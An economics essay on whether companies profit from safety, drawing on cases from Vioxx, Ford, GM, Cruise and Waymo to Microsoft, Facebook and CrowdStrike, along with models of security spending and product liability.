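Tysabri had advantages that Vioxx lacked. Patients with multiple sclerosis had few good alternatives, so many of them would accept a known risk. PML is also so rare in people with working immune systems that two cases were enough to cause alarm, while thousands of extra heart attacks among Vioxx patients could be mistaken for ordinary heart disease. Tysabri's makers could hardly have explained away the PML cases for four years.

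### What delay does to the incentive

If victims or regulators eventually make a company pay a penalty L with probability s, after T years, and the company's interest rate is r, the penalty is worth this much when it decides whether to sell:

s × L / (1 + r)^T.

At 8% interest, a $1bn penalty that is certain to come is worth $630m today if it arrives after six years, as with most of the Vioxx claims. Fortune's *Merck's $4.8 billion Vioxx settlement* (2007) contrasts Vioxx, which most of the science suggested was dangerous only while patients took it, with asbestos, whose victims may fall ill 20 or 30 years after exposure. The same penalty is worth $215m today if it arrives after 20 years, and $99m if it arrives after 30. If only half the victims claim, each figure halves.

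Delay also lowers s. Victims lose records or die, time limits expire, and owners can take their money out of the company. The managers who approved the sale have often retired by then. If only half the victims claim, and they do so 20 years later, courts would have to award more than nine times the harm to deter a company fully, and few companies could pay that.

A company can also influence how long the delay lasts, because harm that looks like ordinary illness stays hidden until somebody pays for a trial large and long enough to reveal it. At Vioxx's peak, each year of delay earned Merck roughly $1.4bn. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety trials of drugs already on sale, so companies no longer decide alone whether to look for harm.

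## How did safety become something carmakers could sell?

A drug's dangers can take years to appear, but engineers can learn a lot about a car's safety from a crash test. Until the late 1970s, buyers rarely saw the results of these tests. Any carmaker could claim that its cars were safe, and buyers had little reason to believe it.

### Ford's 1956 campaign

In September 1955, Ford launched its 1956 models with the industry's first big advertising campaign about safety. All the cars had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly in a crash, and buyers could add seat belts and a padded dashboard. That winter Chevrolet, owned by General Motors (GM), pulled ahead in sales. In January, Ford's managers ordered a return to style and horsepower, and by late summer safety had disappeared from the advertisements. Many people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell,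 according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a note on the campaign from The Henry Ford museum.

The sales figures don't justify that conclusion. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for NHTSA, reports that Ford's share of new car registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. He also reports that factory sales fell by 25.5% at Ford and 26.6% across the industry. But the production totals he gives fell by only 15%, so the registration figures are probably more reliable.

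Ford had expected a terrible year because Chevrolet had restyled its cars and Ford had barely changed its own. Some Ford officials thought the safety campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected. The company had raised its advertising budget by 30%, or about $5m, so each of those extra sales would have cost $25 in advertising. If the campaign accounted only for Ford's rise in market share, it sold about 49,000 extra cars at an advertising cost of about $100 each, still not much for a car that sold for around $2,000. But nobody knows what Ford would have sold without the campaign. In 1957, with new styling and no safety theme, its share rose further, to 30.4%.

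Orders for the optional equipment are better evidence of what buyers wanted. In the first year, 45% of Ford's customers ordered the padding, and between 11% and 14% ordered seat belts. Only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford ran short of belt buckles because it needed 1,000 a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month. But Ford supplied the belts and padding at cost, so the orders show that people wanted safety, but not that Ford made money from it.

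Ronan also repeats a claim by Ralph Nader, the industry's best-known critic, that GM executives pressed Ford to stop. They supposedly feared that advertisements about crashes would put people off driving. The evidence is second-hand, but GM had the most to lose because it sold half the cars in the country.

Even customers who wanted seat belts had trouble choosing them. In 1956, Consumers Union tested 39 brands and found 26 unacceptable, including belts that carmakers offered as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Belts tore or buckles broke under loads they should have withstood. A standards body had considered a common specification but dropped the idea after the carmakers' association objected. Buyers therefore faced the problem Akerlof later described, because good and bad belts looked much the same in the shop.

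### Standards and crash ratings

In 1966, Congress passed two laws that created the agency later renamed NHTSA, and from 1968 all new cars had to have seat belts. A carmaker no longer had to worry that a rival would save money by leaving them out. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the agency, estimated in 2015 that safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives on American roads between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars took more risks, but most later research suggests the extra risk-taking cancelled only part of the benefit.

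Lawmakers could get seat belts into cars more easily than they could make people value them. Most 1974 models had a system that stopped the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it so much that Congress abolished the requirement for this system the same year. In the early 1980s, only about 11% of drivers wore their belts.

A minimum safety standard doesn't help a buyer choose between two cars that both meet it. In 1979, NHTSA began publishing the results of frontal crash tests at 35 miles per hour, 5 more than the legal standard required. A crash at the higher speed involves 36% more energy, enough to reveal differences between cars that had all passed the legal test. At first the agency published technical measurements, which few buyers could interpret, but it introduced star ratings with the 1994 models. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research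 group funded by insurers, began rating cars in its own frontal test in 1995. Insurers pay for many of the injuries in a crash, including injuries to people in other cars, so they gain from safety that a car's buyer might not pay for.

The ratings reflect how well cars protect people in real crashes. In 1994, Kahane examined head-on collisions between cars that had done well in NHTSA's test and cars that had done badly. Belted drivers were 20% to 25% less likely to die in the better-rated car.

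Buyers also seem willing to pay for a lower risk of death. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) cites a 1995 study by Mark Dreyfus and Viscusi, which found that safer cars sold for more. They estimated that buyers paid $2.6m to $3.7m for each death the extra safety would prevent. At that rate, a feature that cut a buyer's chance of dying by one in 10,000 would add $260 to $370 to the price of a car, and a carmaker that could fit it for $100 would make a good profit. The estimate is uncertain because safer cars are often better in other ways, and statistical controls may not account for all of these differences.

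The effect of a single rating on sales is harder to isolate. In 1997, a new European testing programme gave one star to the Rover 100, a small car based on a 1980 design. Sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it by the end of the year, although it would probably have dropped such an old car soon anyway. The effect on design is clearer. Carmakers complained that the tests were too strict for any car to earn four stars, but five months later a Volvo earned that rating.

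But carmakers improve what the testers measure. In 2012, the insurers' institute began testing crashes in which only the driver's-side front corner hits an obstacle, and just three of the first 11 cars performed acceptably. Many carmakers then strengthened their designs. In 2016, the institute took seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating in this test and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one did equally well. Several companies had apparently strengthened the side that earned a rating more than the other.

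Airbags show how a law can help create a selling point. In 1971, Lee Iacocca, then president of Ford, complained to President Nixon about the safety rules that would require them. By the late 1980s he was running Chrysler, which made driver's airbags standard and advertised them heavily. A federal rule was by then forcing carmakers to fit either airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically, and many drivers found the automatic belts irritating. Every carmaker had to pay for one or the other, and those that chose airbags had a better product to sell.

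### What the Ford Pinto memo calculated

The Ford Pinto, a cheap small car launched in 1970, had its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) claimed that fires in Pinto crashes had killed at least 500 people and perhaps 900. The magazine also published figures from an internal Ford memo that compared the cost of a safety change with the value of the lives it would save. In the popular version, Ford worked out that paying the victims of rear-end fires would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto.

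The memo was about a different problem. The law professor Gary Schwartz explained in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford had prepared it for NHTSA in response to a proposed rule on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. It covered 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, roughly what the whole industry sold in a year, according to Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977), which reprints the calculation:

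benefit = 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 burn injuries × $67,000 + 2,100 vehicles × $700 = $49.5m

cost = 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5m.

Ford was estimating the costs and benefits to society, as regulators do when they consider a rule, not its own profit. But the $200,000 it put on a life was far too low. Viscusi traces that figure to typical court awards, while Schwartz traces it to NHTSA. In either case it mostly covered lost earnings, which are much less than people will pay to reduce their risk of death. The change would have been worth making if each death were valued at about $690,000 or more. By 2013 the US Department of Transportation was using $9.1m, or about $1.8m in 1973 dollars. At that value, the benefits would have been more than twice the costs.

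The Pinto was about as dangerous as other small cars overall. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites Schwartz's figures of 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire each year per million Pintos on the road, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general. But the Pinto's death rate in rear-end collisions with fire was about 22% higher than that of other small cars. That comparison is rough, because the Volkswagen Beetle had its tank at the front and later Pintos had a safer design. In 1978, NHTSA counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires, far fewer than the magazine had claimed. Ford then recalled about 1.4 million cars to fit a plastic shield for the tank and a longer filler pipe.

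Ford did compare safety with profit in other documents. After a fire killed a passenger in a different model, the Mustang II, a Georgia court quoted an internal recommendation to save $20.9m by delaying fuel-system improvements until 1976. The jury awarded $8m in punitive damages to punish Ford and deter it from doing the same again. The award was less than half of the saving, although Ford faced other claims.

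### The General Motors ignition switch

Viscusi argues that punishing companies for weighing costs against risks can discourage them from studying risks at all. In 1999, a California jury awarded $4.8bn in punitive damages against GM after a fuel-tank fire, though a judge later cut this to about $1bn. The jurors had seen a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer estimated that preventing all such fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. GM later told its staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and even "safety" in reports. Viscusi suspects that fear of lawsuits helped create this habit, but acknowledges that nobody has shown it.

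In 2002, GM approved an ignition switch that turned too easily. The driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and could stop the airbags from working. GM put the switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, and drivers soon reported that their engines had cut out. GM staff classified the fault as a convenience issue because a driver could still steer and brake, though with more effort.

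In 2005, an engineering manager estimated that a better switch would cost 90 cents per car, plus $400,000 for new machinery. Even for all 2.2 million American cars that GM later recalled, the total would have been about $2.4m. GM didn't make the change. The following year, an engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. Investigators who later compared older and newer Cobalts couldn't tell why the newer ones had fewer problems.

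By 2007, GM had estimated that a recall would cost $100m, and NHTSA officials had raised a fatal crash with the company. GM carried out more internal reviews but did not begin the recall until February 2014, after an engineer hired by a lawyer for a dead driver's family had taken two switches apart and found the difference between them. GM first attributed 13 deaths to the switch. Its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid $594.5m.

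NHTSA fined GM $35m, the most the law allowed. In September 2015, GM agreed to pay $900m to settle a criminal case over its failure to disclose the defect, and at about the same time set aside $275m for more injury claims. These sums and the compensation fund total $1.8bn, not counting repairs or other lawsuits. Prosecutors charged no employees.

These numbers make the delay look foolish even for a company that cared only about profit. Spending $100m on a recall in 2007 would have avoided the later $1.8bn, while if GM waited and the defect came out, it would pay for both. Waiting would save money on average only if the chance of discovery was below about 5%, or about 9% counting seven years' interest at 8% on the $100m. The real chance was surely higher, since a federal regulator was already asking about a death.

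GM's managers couldn't have known how large the bill would become, but Viscusi found no public evidence that GM ever weighed the deaths it expected against the cost of a recall. An investigation commissioned by GM described meetings in which everyone agreed that something should be done, and then nobody did it. Mary Barra, the chief executive, called this the "GM nod". A large penalty can't deter a company if its staff never tell senior managers that people are dying.

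The Transportation Department valued a life at $9.1m, which puts the loss from 124 deaths at about $1.1bn. GM therefore probably ended up paying for most of the harm that its fund recognised, and perhaps more than the full amount. Customers hardly reacted to the recalls, which covered about 30 million vehicles worldwide, and GM sold 5% more vehicles in the United States in 2014 than in 2013. Almost all of the cost to GM came from prosecutors and victims' claims, and its fine from NHTSA was too small to matter.

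### Do recalls make later cars safer?

A recall repairs cars already on the road, and it may also lead the manufacturer to build better ones. *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004), by Pamela Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee, compared recalls that carmakers started themselves with those that the regulator forced. Voluntary recalls led to a larger fall in later forced recalls than forced ones did. Haunschild and Rhee suggest that a company under orders does only what the regulator asks, while one that acts voluntarily is more likely to search for the cause.

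Their result could have a simpler explanation. A company that habitually recalls cars early leaves the regulator with fewer recalls to order, even if its cars are no better. Injuries are therefore a more useful measure than recalls alone.

In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013) followed 27 makes of car, belonging to 14 companies, from 1995 to 2011. For each make and year, they divided the number of cars recalled by the previous year's sales. They then looked at how many problems owners of new cars reported the next year, and at further recalls and injuries from vehicle faults the year after that.

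Larger recalls were followed by modest improvements in all three. When a make's recalls rose by an unusually large amount, equal to about four years' sales, it later had 4 to 7 fewer injuries per million cars sold (the average was 70) and 0.3 to 0.4 fewer recalls a year (the average was seven).

Part of the fall in injuries could come from repairing the recalled cars. But owners of new cars also reported fewer problems, even with models the recall hadn't covered, which suggests that the companies had learned something. Chance may account for part of the pattern, because the year after an unusually bad one tends to be better even if nobody learns anything. Kalaignanam and colleagues reduced this problem by allowing for each make's earlier results, but couldn't eliminate it. Their measure of reliability also covers only the first 90 days of ownership, which is too short to reveal many dangerous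 faults.

The improvement in reliability after a large recall was concentrated among brands that consumers rated poorly, while highly rated brands showed no clear gain. A good reputation can make a company careful to avoid failures, but loyal customers are quicker to forgive a recall, as the peanut butter study found, and a company that expects forgiveness has less reason to change. Companies also improved more when they had more cash and higher profits, and when their models shared parts and factories, probably because a lesson from one car then applied to the others.

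### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless taxis shift the choice of safety equipment from individual car buyers to the company that runs the service, which owns the cars and controls the software. Passengers buy one ride at a time. GM's Cruise and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, both ran such taxis in San Francisco in 2023.

On October 2 that year, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and tried to play a video of the accident over a poor internet connection, but didn't mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company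 had misrepresented their safety.

Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, recalled the software in 950 cars, lost its chief executive and cut about a quarter of its staff. A law firm it hired to investigate didn't find that its leaders had set out to deceive regulators, but blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Federal and state authorities fined it only about $2.1m in total. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business, after investing more than $10bn. As with Boeing, losing permission to operate cost far more than the fines.

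Waymo has had recalls too. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo's software misjudged how the pickup would move. Waymo fixed the software and then recalled the old version. It issued further recalls after its cars hit a telephone pole, ran into gates and chains, and illegally passed stopped school buses. The school bus recall, in December 2025, covered about 3,000 cars.

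Waymo still grew, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 by May 2025 and more than 400,000 by February 2026, when investors valued it at $126bn. Recalls are cheap for Waymo because it can update its own fleet overnight, so it has much less reason to delay one than GM had with the ignition switch.

Some Waymo passengers may be paying extra for safety. Obi, an app that compares taxi prices, found in spring 2025 that the average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber. But people also like riding without a driver, and many enjoy the novelty, so it's unclear how much of the extra $4.85 is for safety. Waymo can point to a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips, which estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. Waymo's researchers wrote the study,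 though they published the underlying crash data.

Waymo and Cruise differed in too many other ways to conclude that Waymo won because it was honest with regulators. Waymo had been working on driverless cars since 2009, four years longer than Cruise, and expanded more slowly. California had already made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet in August 2023, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. Cruise was also unlucky, since a human driver caused the first collision on October 2. And Waymo hasn't always done what public officials wanted. In late 2025, its cars were still illegally passing school buses in Austin, Texas, after a software fix. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off the buses, and Waymo refused.

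The finances of Cruise's and Waymo's owners may have mattered as much as the two companies' conduct. Cruise lost about $2.7bn in 2023, so every month without passengers was expensive, and its owner, GM, also had to pay for its own move to electric cars. Alphabet, which had much more cash, promised Waymo another $5bn in July 2024, five months before GM gave up on Cruise's taxis.

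## Does insecure software cost its maker money?

Security failures cost software makers money, but typically much less than they cost everyone else, and few existing customers leave. Waymo can fix a fault in its whole fleet overnight because it owns the cars as well as the software. Most software makers can also issue fixes cheaply, but their products run on other people's computers, and those people usually pay when an attacker gets in.

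### Why software makers can sell insecure products

Business software usually comes with a licence that promises very little and limits damages to roughly what the customer paid. American courts have often enforced these limits. In 2000, the supreme court of Washington State upheld one against Mortenson, a construction company that had bid $1.95m too low because of a bug in its bidding software. Lawsuits have also been rare. Only about 4% of reported data breaches led to litigation in American federal courts, according to research cited in *Measuring the Cost of Software Vulnerabilities*. New European rules will make liability harder to avoid.

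A software maker can also sell a product now and fix it later, because repairing a million copies costs little more than repairing one. Arora, Caulkins and Telang showed in a 2006 model that this gives companies with large markets more reason to release early and send out repairs, called patches, afterwards. Customers can benefit from early release because they get a useful program sooner. But a patch protects only the people who install it. In January 2003, the Slammer worm spread around the world in minutes through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier.

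The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. Many programs become more useful as more people use them. Developers write for the most popular system, which attracts more users, so a small early lead can grow into control of the market. A company that delays its product to make it secure may lose the market to a faster rival. Strict security can also drive away the outside developers a company needs, because it makes their programs harder to write. Anderson therefore thinks it is often rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

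Once customers have chosen a product, switching to another is expensive. Suppose a supplier's poor security costs a business $1.5m more than a competitor's product would, but moving its data and retraining its staff would cost $2m. The business will stay, and the supplier loses nothing. Anderson cites a result from network economics that the value of a company's customers equals what it would cost them all to switch. A thousand customers like this one would be worth $2bn, which gives the supplier a strong reason to win customers first and improve security later.

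Many victims of insecure software aren't its maker's customers. Attackers often take over badly protected computers and use them to flood someone else's website with traffic. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's point that a person might spend $100 to protect their own computer, but not $1 to stop it being used against Amazon. *Information Security Economics* describes a similar argument by Camp and Wolfram, who compared insecure computers to air pollution.

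Banks protected their cash machines better where they were more likely to bear the losses from fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint about a withdrawal had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but used the money more effectively, so they had much less fraud.

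Buyers would also struggle to reward a more secure product. Anderson applies Akerlof's account of used cars to security software, because customers can't tell the good products from the bad. Independent testing could help, as it did with cars, but under an international scheme called the Common Criteria, the software maker chooses and pays the tester, so it can shop around for whoever asks the fewest questions.

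Even an expensive search for flaws may give customers little extra protection. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, with only a 1% chance of finding the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his assumptions imply the lower figures.) The defender does better by removing a whole class of bugs at once, for example by improving the tool that turns code into a working program.

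### How much should a company spend on security?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect its own data. They call the chance that an attack succeeds v if the company spends nothing extra, and S(z, v) if it spends z dollars. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The expected net benefit of the spending is

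[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

The amount of spending that maximises this depends on S, and Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1),

where α and β measure how much protection each dollar buys.

Suppose a company faces a 20% chance of an attack that would cost it $2m if it succeeded, so L is $400,000, and any attack is certain to succeed without extra protection. On the first curve, with β = 1 and α = 0.00001, the best amount to spend is (√(αL) − 1)/α, or $100,000. This halves the chance that an attack succeeds and cuts the expected loss to $200,000. A second $100,000 would cut the expected loss by only about $67,000 more.

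The company in this example spends 25% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both families, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. The curve in the opening worked example belongs to the second family. The company there that bore 30% of the harm came very close to this limit, spending $11m against an expected loss of $30m.

With the second curve, a company may do best by leaving its most exposed systems unprotected. With the same α and L, it should spend nothing on a system if an attack's chance of success is below about 10%, because the system is already safe enough, or above about 70%, because protecting it costs too much. This may make sense for the company, but the data on those systems may belong to someone else.

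The 37% limit holds only in some cases. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held for other curves, and later researchers found some that meet the same basic assumptions but for which the best spending is half of the expected loss. With slightly looser assumptions, it can approach the whole loss. The limit also assumes that a company can buy security in small pieces. If the only way to prevent an expected loss of $400,000 is to replace a system for $300,000, the company should spend 75% of the expected loss.

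A more important limitation is that L includes only the company's own loss. Suppose the breach in the example would also cause customers an expected $1.2m of harm that the company doesn't have to pay for. The company will still spend $100,000, and half of all attacks will succeed. If it counted customers' losses as well as its own, it would spend $300,000 and only a quarter would succeed.

### What breaches do to share prices

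Investors seem to expect most breaches to cost a company little. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) studied 79 cases between 2000 and early 2006 in which listed companies exposed personal data. The companies' shares lost an average of 0.41% on the day of the news and 0.58% over two days, after adjusting for the market's movement. By the tenth day they had gained an average of 1.3%, but share prices vary so much over ten days that this is indistinguishable from zero. *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* (Kannan, Rees and Sridhar, 2007) found no significant loss.

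Deliberate attacks may do more damage than lost laptops and careless emails. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?*, studied only attacks by outsiders reported from 2005 to 2017. The targets' shares fell by an average of 0.84% over three days, and by 1.09% if the attackers took financial information such as card numbers. Other attacks had no significant effect.

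Kamiya and colleagues put the average loss at $495m per attack, which is probably too high because they multiplied the average percentage loss by the average value of the companies. Acquisti and colleagues got more than $140m per breach with the same method, but only about $10m when they calculated each company's loss separately and took the average. The second figure was lower because the largest companies' shares hardly fell.

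Companies sometimes lose customers after a cyberattack. Kamiya and colleagues found that sales grew more slowly for three years after attacks that exposed financial information, especially at large companies and at retailers, whose customers can easily shop elsewhere. Target, an American retail chain, lost the data of almost 70 million customers in 2013. Its operating profit fell by $1.58bn over the following year, according to NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks*, while the direct costs of the attack were only $292m. But Target was also losing heavily on a failed expansion into Canada, so the breach can't explain the whole fall.

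Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) again found in the published version, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, that when attackers took financial information, shareholders lost much more than the direct costs. Shares of other companies in the same industry also fell, as happened to careful toy makers after the lead recalls.

Most of these companies had failed to protect data, often while using software written by others. Telang and Wattal (2007) studied software makers instead. Across 147 announcements of security flaws, the maker's shares fell by about 0.6% on average. The fall was larger if the company was small, faced more competition or had no patch ready. Software makers therefore lose some market value even when their licences protect them.

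Investors may also price in some of the danger before any attack. Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2023) used companies' annual reports to estimate how exposed each was to cyberattacks. Shares in the most exposed companies returned up to 8.3% more per year than the others. If investors demand that extra return for accepting the risk, exposed companies pay more to raise money even if they are never attacked, and an event study would miss this cost. But their shares may have returned more for other reasons.

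A software maker's share price also leaves out everyone else's losses. In 2017, the NotPetya attack spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva estimated in 2023 that disruption to those companies' customers multiplied the initial loss of profit about fourfold.

### Microsoft puts security first

In 2001, the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's web server software. The research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both to look for alternatives. Apache, a free alternative, already ran more websites than Microsoft's software did. Anderson presented his paper that December, according to *Security Economics*, his later history of the field. A month later, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features.

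Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 engineers took security training and searched their code for flaws. It estimated the cost at $100m, about a third of 1% of that year's revenue. Microsoft counted 62 serious security bulletins for Windows 2000 in its first year on sale, and 24 for Windows Server 2003.

Microsoft's security improved slowly. The Blaster worm infected a huge number of Windows computers in August 2003, and Microsoft moved engineers from Windows Vista, the next version, to a large security update for the existing one. This contributed to Vista's long delay, and it didn't reach most customers until early 2007.

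Few people left Windows because of the worms or the delay, and it still ran on more than 90% of personal computers. Microsoft's revenue grew from $28bn in its 2002 financial year to $51bn in 2007. Businesses had built their systems around Windows programs, and replacing them would have cost much more than cleaning up after a worm.

Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser, is a useful comparison because anyone could replace it for free in a few minutes. In 2004, after a series of attacks through the browser, a US government-backed security team suggested using a different one, among other precautions. Firefox came out that November, and by the end of 2008 Internet Explorer's market share had fallen from about 95% to about 70%. Security wasn't the only reason, since Firefox also had better features, but with the same reputation, Microsoft lost far more customers where switching was easy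 than where it was hard.

Investors reacted little to routine flaws. TechCentral.ie's *Security disclosures tip the stock market* (2008) reports that the security company McAfee found Microsoft's shares were usually lower on days when Microsoft released patches. The effect was small and short-lived, and McAfee had an interest in finding an effect.

Microsoft's commitment to security later weakened. In 2023, Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's online service. A government review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called its security culture inadequate. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, again told staff to put security first, and the company tied part of senior executives' pay to it. Microsoft's revenue still grew by 16% that financial year. It also earned more than $20bn a year from security products,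 so some customers were paying it to protect them from attacks on its other products.

### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

Facebook's problem was a permissive policy rather than a bug. Until 2015, an app on Facebook could collect data about its users and their friends. A researcher used a personality quiz to gather data on up to 87 million people this way, then passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of the transfer in 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but didn't tell the people affected.

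Newspapers reported the full story in March 2018. Facebook's shares fell by about 18% in ten days, then recovered within two months. The company's revenue rose by 37% that year, to $55.8bn, and by another 27% in 2019. In a Pew survey, 26% of American adults who used Facebook said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year, yet the number of people using the service daily in the United States and Canada rose slightly during 2018.

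Users could leave Facebook for free, but they couldn't take their friends with them. Many who did leave spent more time on Instagram, which Facebook owned. Facebook's paying customers were advertisers, who had lost no data and wanted to reach the people who stayed.

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a $5bn penalty to the Federal Trade Commission, by far the largest the agency had imposed for a privacy violation. It was less than a quarter of the company's 2018 profit. Facebook's shares rose by almost 2% when news of the amount came out, because the company had already warned investors to expect between $3bn and $5bn. The settlement also covered other privacy violations, but even if the whole penalty is attributed to Cambridge Analytica, it comes to about $57 for each person whose data reached that firm. Facebook's 2018 revenue per user in the United States and Canada was about $112.

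Facebook may have spent more on repairing the damage than it paid in penalties. Its operating profit fell from 50% of revenue in 2017 to 41% in 2019, not counting the penalty. At 2019 revenue, that difference is more than $6bn a year. Part of that money paid for a large increase in safety and security staff, but part went to new data centres and other projects. In July 2018, when the company warned of slower growth and higher spending, its shares fell 19% in a day, a bigger fall than the scandal itself had caused.

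### CrowdStrike and the 2024 outage

CrowdStrike sells software that watches business computers for attacks. On July 19, 2024, it sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update used 21 pieces of input where the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automated checks missed the mistake, and the company sent the update to all its customers at once. Testing it on a small group of computers first would probably have caught the problem at very little cost.

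The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4bn. CrowdStrike reported about $95m in related costs over the nine months to April 2025, less than 2% of that figure. Its shares fell by 11% on the day and by more than a third within two weeks, partly because technology shares as a whole were falling. They had passed their pre-outage price by late November 2024 and were roughly a third above it at the end of 2025.

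Customers could have moved to competitors such as SentinelOne or Microsoft, but a large business would have had to replace the software on thousands of computers and risk missing an attack in the meantime. Many had contracts lasting several years, and CrowdStrike offered them extra products and flexible terms to stay. It reported keeping 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, and the figure was still 97% in October 2025, after many contracts had come up for renewal.

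New sales suffered more. In the quarter after the outage, CrowdStrike added $153m in annual subscriptions, compared with $223m a year earlier. Subscriptions had been growing at 32% a year before the outage but grew by 23% in the year to January 2025. If growth had been 30%, CrowdStrike would have ended that year with about $230m more in annual subscriptions. Some slowdown was likely anyway as the company grew, and part of the lost revenue reflected the concessions to existing customers. New customers have no switching costs to hold them, so a company that depends on fast growth has more reason to protect its reputation than one that already controls its market.

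The lawsuits against CrowdStrike have done little damage so far. A federal judge in Texas dismissed a claim by airline passengers in June 2025 and one by shareholders in January 2026. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500m, has a stronger case. CrowdStrike argues that its contract limits what it owes Delta to a few million dollars. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed most of Delta's claims to proceed, including one for gross negligence, which could get around that limit if Delta proves it.

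## Does legal liability make safety profitable?

CrowdStrike can cite a contract that limits what it owes Delta. A carmaker usually can't use a contract to limit what it owes someone its car injures, because courts rarely enforce terms that waive a consumer's right to compensation for physical injury. Product liability therefore makes companies pay for some of the harm they cause, so more of their spending on safety pays for itself.

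An American who sues a manufacturer over an injury usually has to show that the unit differed from its intended design, that the company failed to warn of a danger, or that the design itself was unsafe. To prove that a design was unsafe, the victim generally has to show that a safer one was available at a reasonable cost. If a $10 part would have prevented $50 of expected injuries per lawnmower, a company that left it out should have to pay. In theory, this test leads the company to choose the design it would choose if it bore all the harm itself.

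### How much does liability add?

Liability adds little safety if customers and regulators have already made a company careful. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that this is often true of widely sold products such as cars and drugs, because journalists and regulators look for dangers that could affect thousands of people. Liability is also expensive, because the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

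The worked example of a $1,000m accident at the start shows how this argument depends on how much of the harm the company would bear without lawsuits. The table's assumptions are that liability makes the company bear all the remaining harm and that legal costs equal the payments to victims.

| Share of the harm the company bears without liability | Saving if liability makes it bear the rest | Legal costs | Net gain to society |
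|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $67m | $9m | $58m |
| 30% | $11m | $7m | $4m |
| 50% | $3m | $5m | −$2m |

Liability is well worth its cost in the top row of the table and wasteful in the bottom row. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is about companies near the bottom of the table. They accept that the case for liability is stronger when a product harms strangers, who can't punish the company by shopping elsewhere.

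Liability can also improve people's decisions about what to buy. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and does an average of $1 of harm to its owner, but buyers think the harm is 75 cents. Someone who values it at $10.85 will buy it for $10 and lose 15 cents on average. If the company has to pay for the harm, the price rises to $11 and that person doesn't buy. But the price must also cover the company's legal costs, which can put off people who would have gained from the product.

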